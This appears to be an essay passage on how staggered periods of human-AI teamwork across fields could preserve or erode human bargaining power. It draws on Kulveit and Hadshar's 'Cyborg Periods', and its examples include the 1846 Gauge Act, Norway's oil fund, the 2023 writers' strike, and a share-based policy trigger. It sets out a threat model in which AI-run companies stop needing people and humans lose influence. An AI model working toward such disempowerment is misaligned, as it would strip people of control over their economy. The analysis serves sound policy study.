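Sixteen years is much of a career, but a person would have to change fields four times to spend all of it on hybrid teams. The five hybrid periods add up to 20 field-years, so on average only 1.25 of the five fields would be hybrid at once. For most of the time, an observer could find one field where people and AIs are close partners and several where they aren't.

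The staggering matters most for step 3. An AI-run company that can do four of the five kinds of work without people still needs them if the fifth is essential, such as repairing power stations. People keep some bargaining power until teams in the last essential field no longer need them, which could be long after the first teams have shed their human members. By then, only people with the skills still needed may have much bargaining power.

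The gaps between fields may also shrink if AI research is one of the early fields, since AIs could then speed up progress in the others. If fields started one year apart and each was still hybrid for four years, the whole sequence would take eight years, half as long as with the wider gaps. More of the economy would be hybrid at once, with up to four fields overlapping.

### What a short hybrid period could leave behind

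Kulveit and Hadshar argued in *Cyborg Periods* that even brief hybrid periods could be decisive. People working with AI can do more than people could before it, so they have more influence over what happens next. They also know more about what very advanced AI will be like than anyone planning years earlier did. Many of the main decisions about where to use AI will probably be made during these periods. Once AIs are clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

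Kulveit and Hadshar don't assume that people would use this influence well. Hybrid teams might widen inequalities between people or make dangerous technology faster. Much could depend on whether AI improves people's ability to negotiate and keep agreements before it automates AI research. If it does, governments might agree on limits while they can still enforce them. If not, they might still be negotiating when the systems they want to limit are already in use.

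Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that anyone can predict the order well. They recommend getting better at correcting course and practising with hybrid teams in the fields where automation is furthest ahead. The practice could be useful in other fields too, because teams need time to learn their AI's weaknesses and a good way to divide the work.

A brief period can matter much only if its decisions outlast it. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railways about how far apart the rails should be. British trains still use the gauge that the act favoured, because every new line and locomotive made changing it more expensive. Technical standards for AI could last in the same way, such as a requirement that every company's systems keep records in a form that inspectors can read.

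Laws that protect people's income or influence don't have this advantage, because someone may gain by repealing them. Norway is an encouraging example. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. It didn't become like the states that live on oil and neglect their citizens. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show that such institutions would survive if the government didn't need people's work or taxes.

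Agreements between workers and employers may be shorter-lived. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the contract ran for less than three years. Each renewal depends on how much the studios need writers at the time. Shares last longer because people keep them when their jobs end. If employees bargained for shares as well as job protection while companies still needed their work, they would still own those shares after the hybrid period.

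Davidson thinks much of this can wait because a gradual loss of influence would give people time to see the problem and better AI to help them solve it. That is reasonable if the warning signs come early. But in the economic models, wages can rise for years before they fall, so people may feel secure while their bargaining power is about to disappear.

Governments could prepare for this without knowing when it will happen. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. A law could use a similar measure as a trigger, automatically giving everyone shares in AI companies once labour's part of national income fell below a chosen level. Voters could pass that law while employers and the government still needed their work, and it would take effect once their work was no longer needed. A later government could still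 repeal the law, but would have to take away shares that people already owned or expected to receive.
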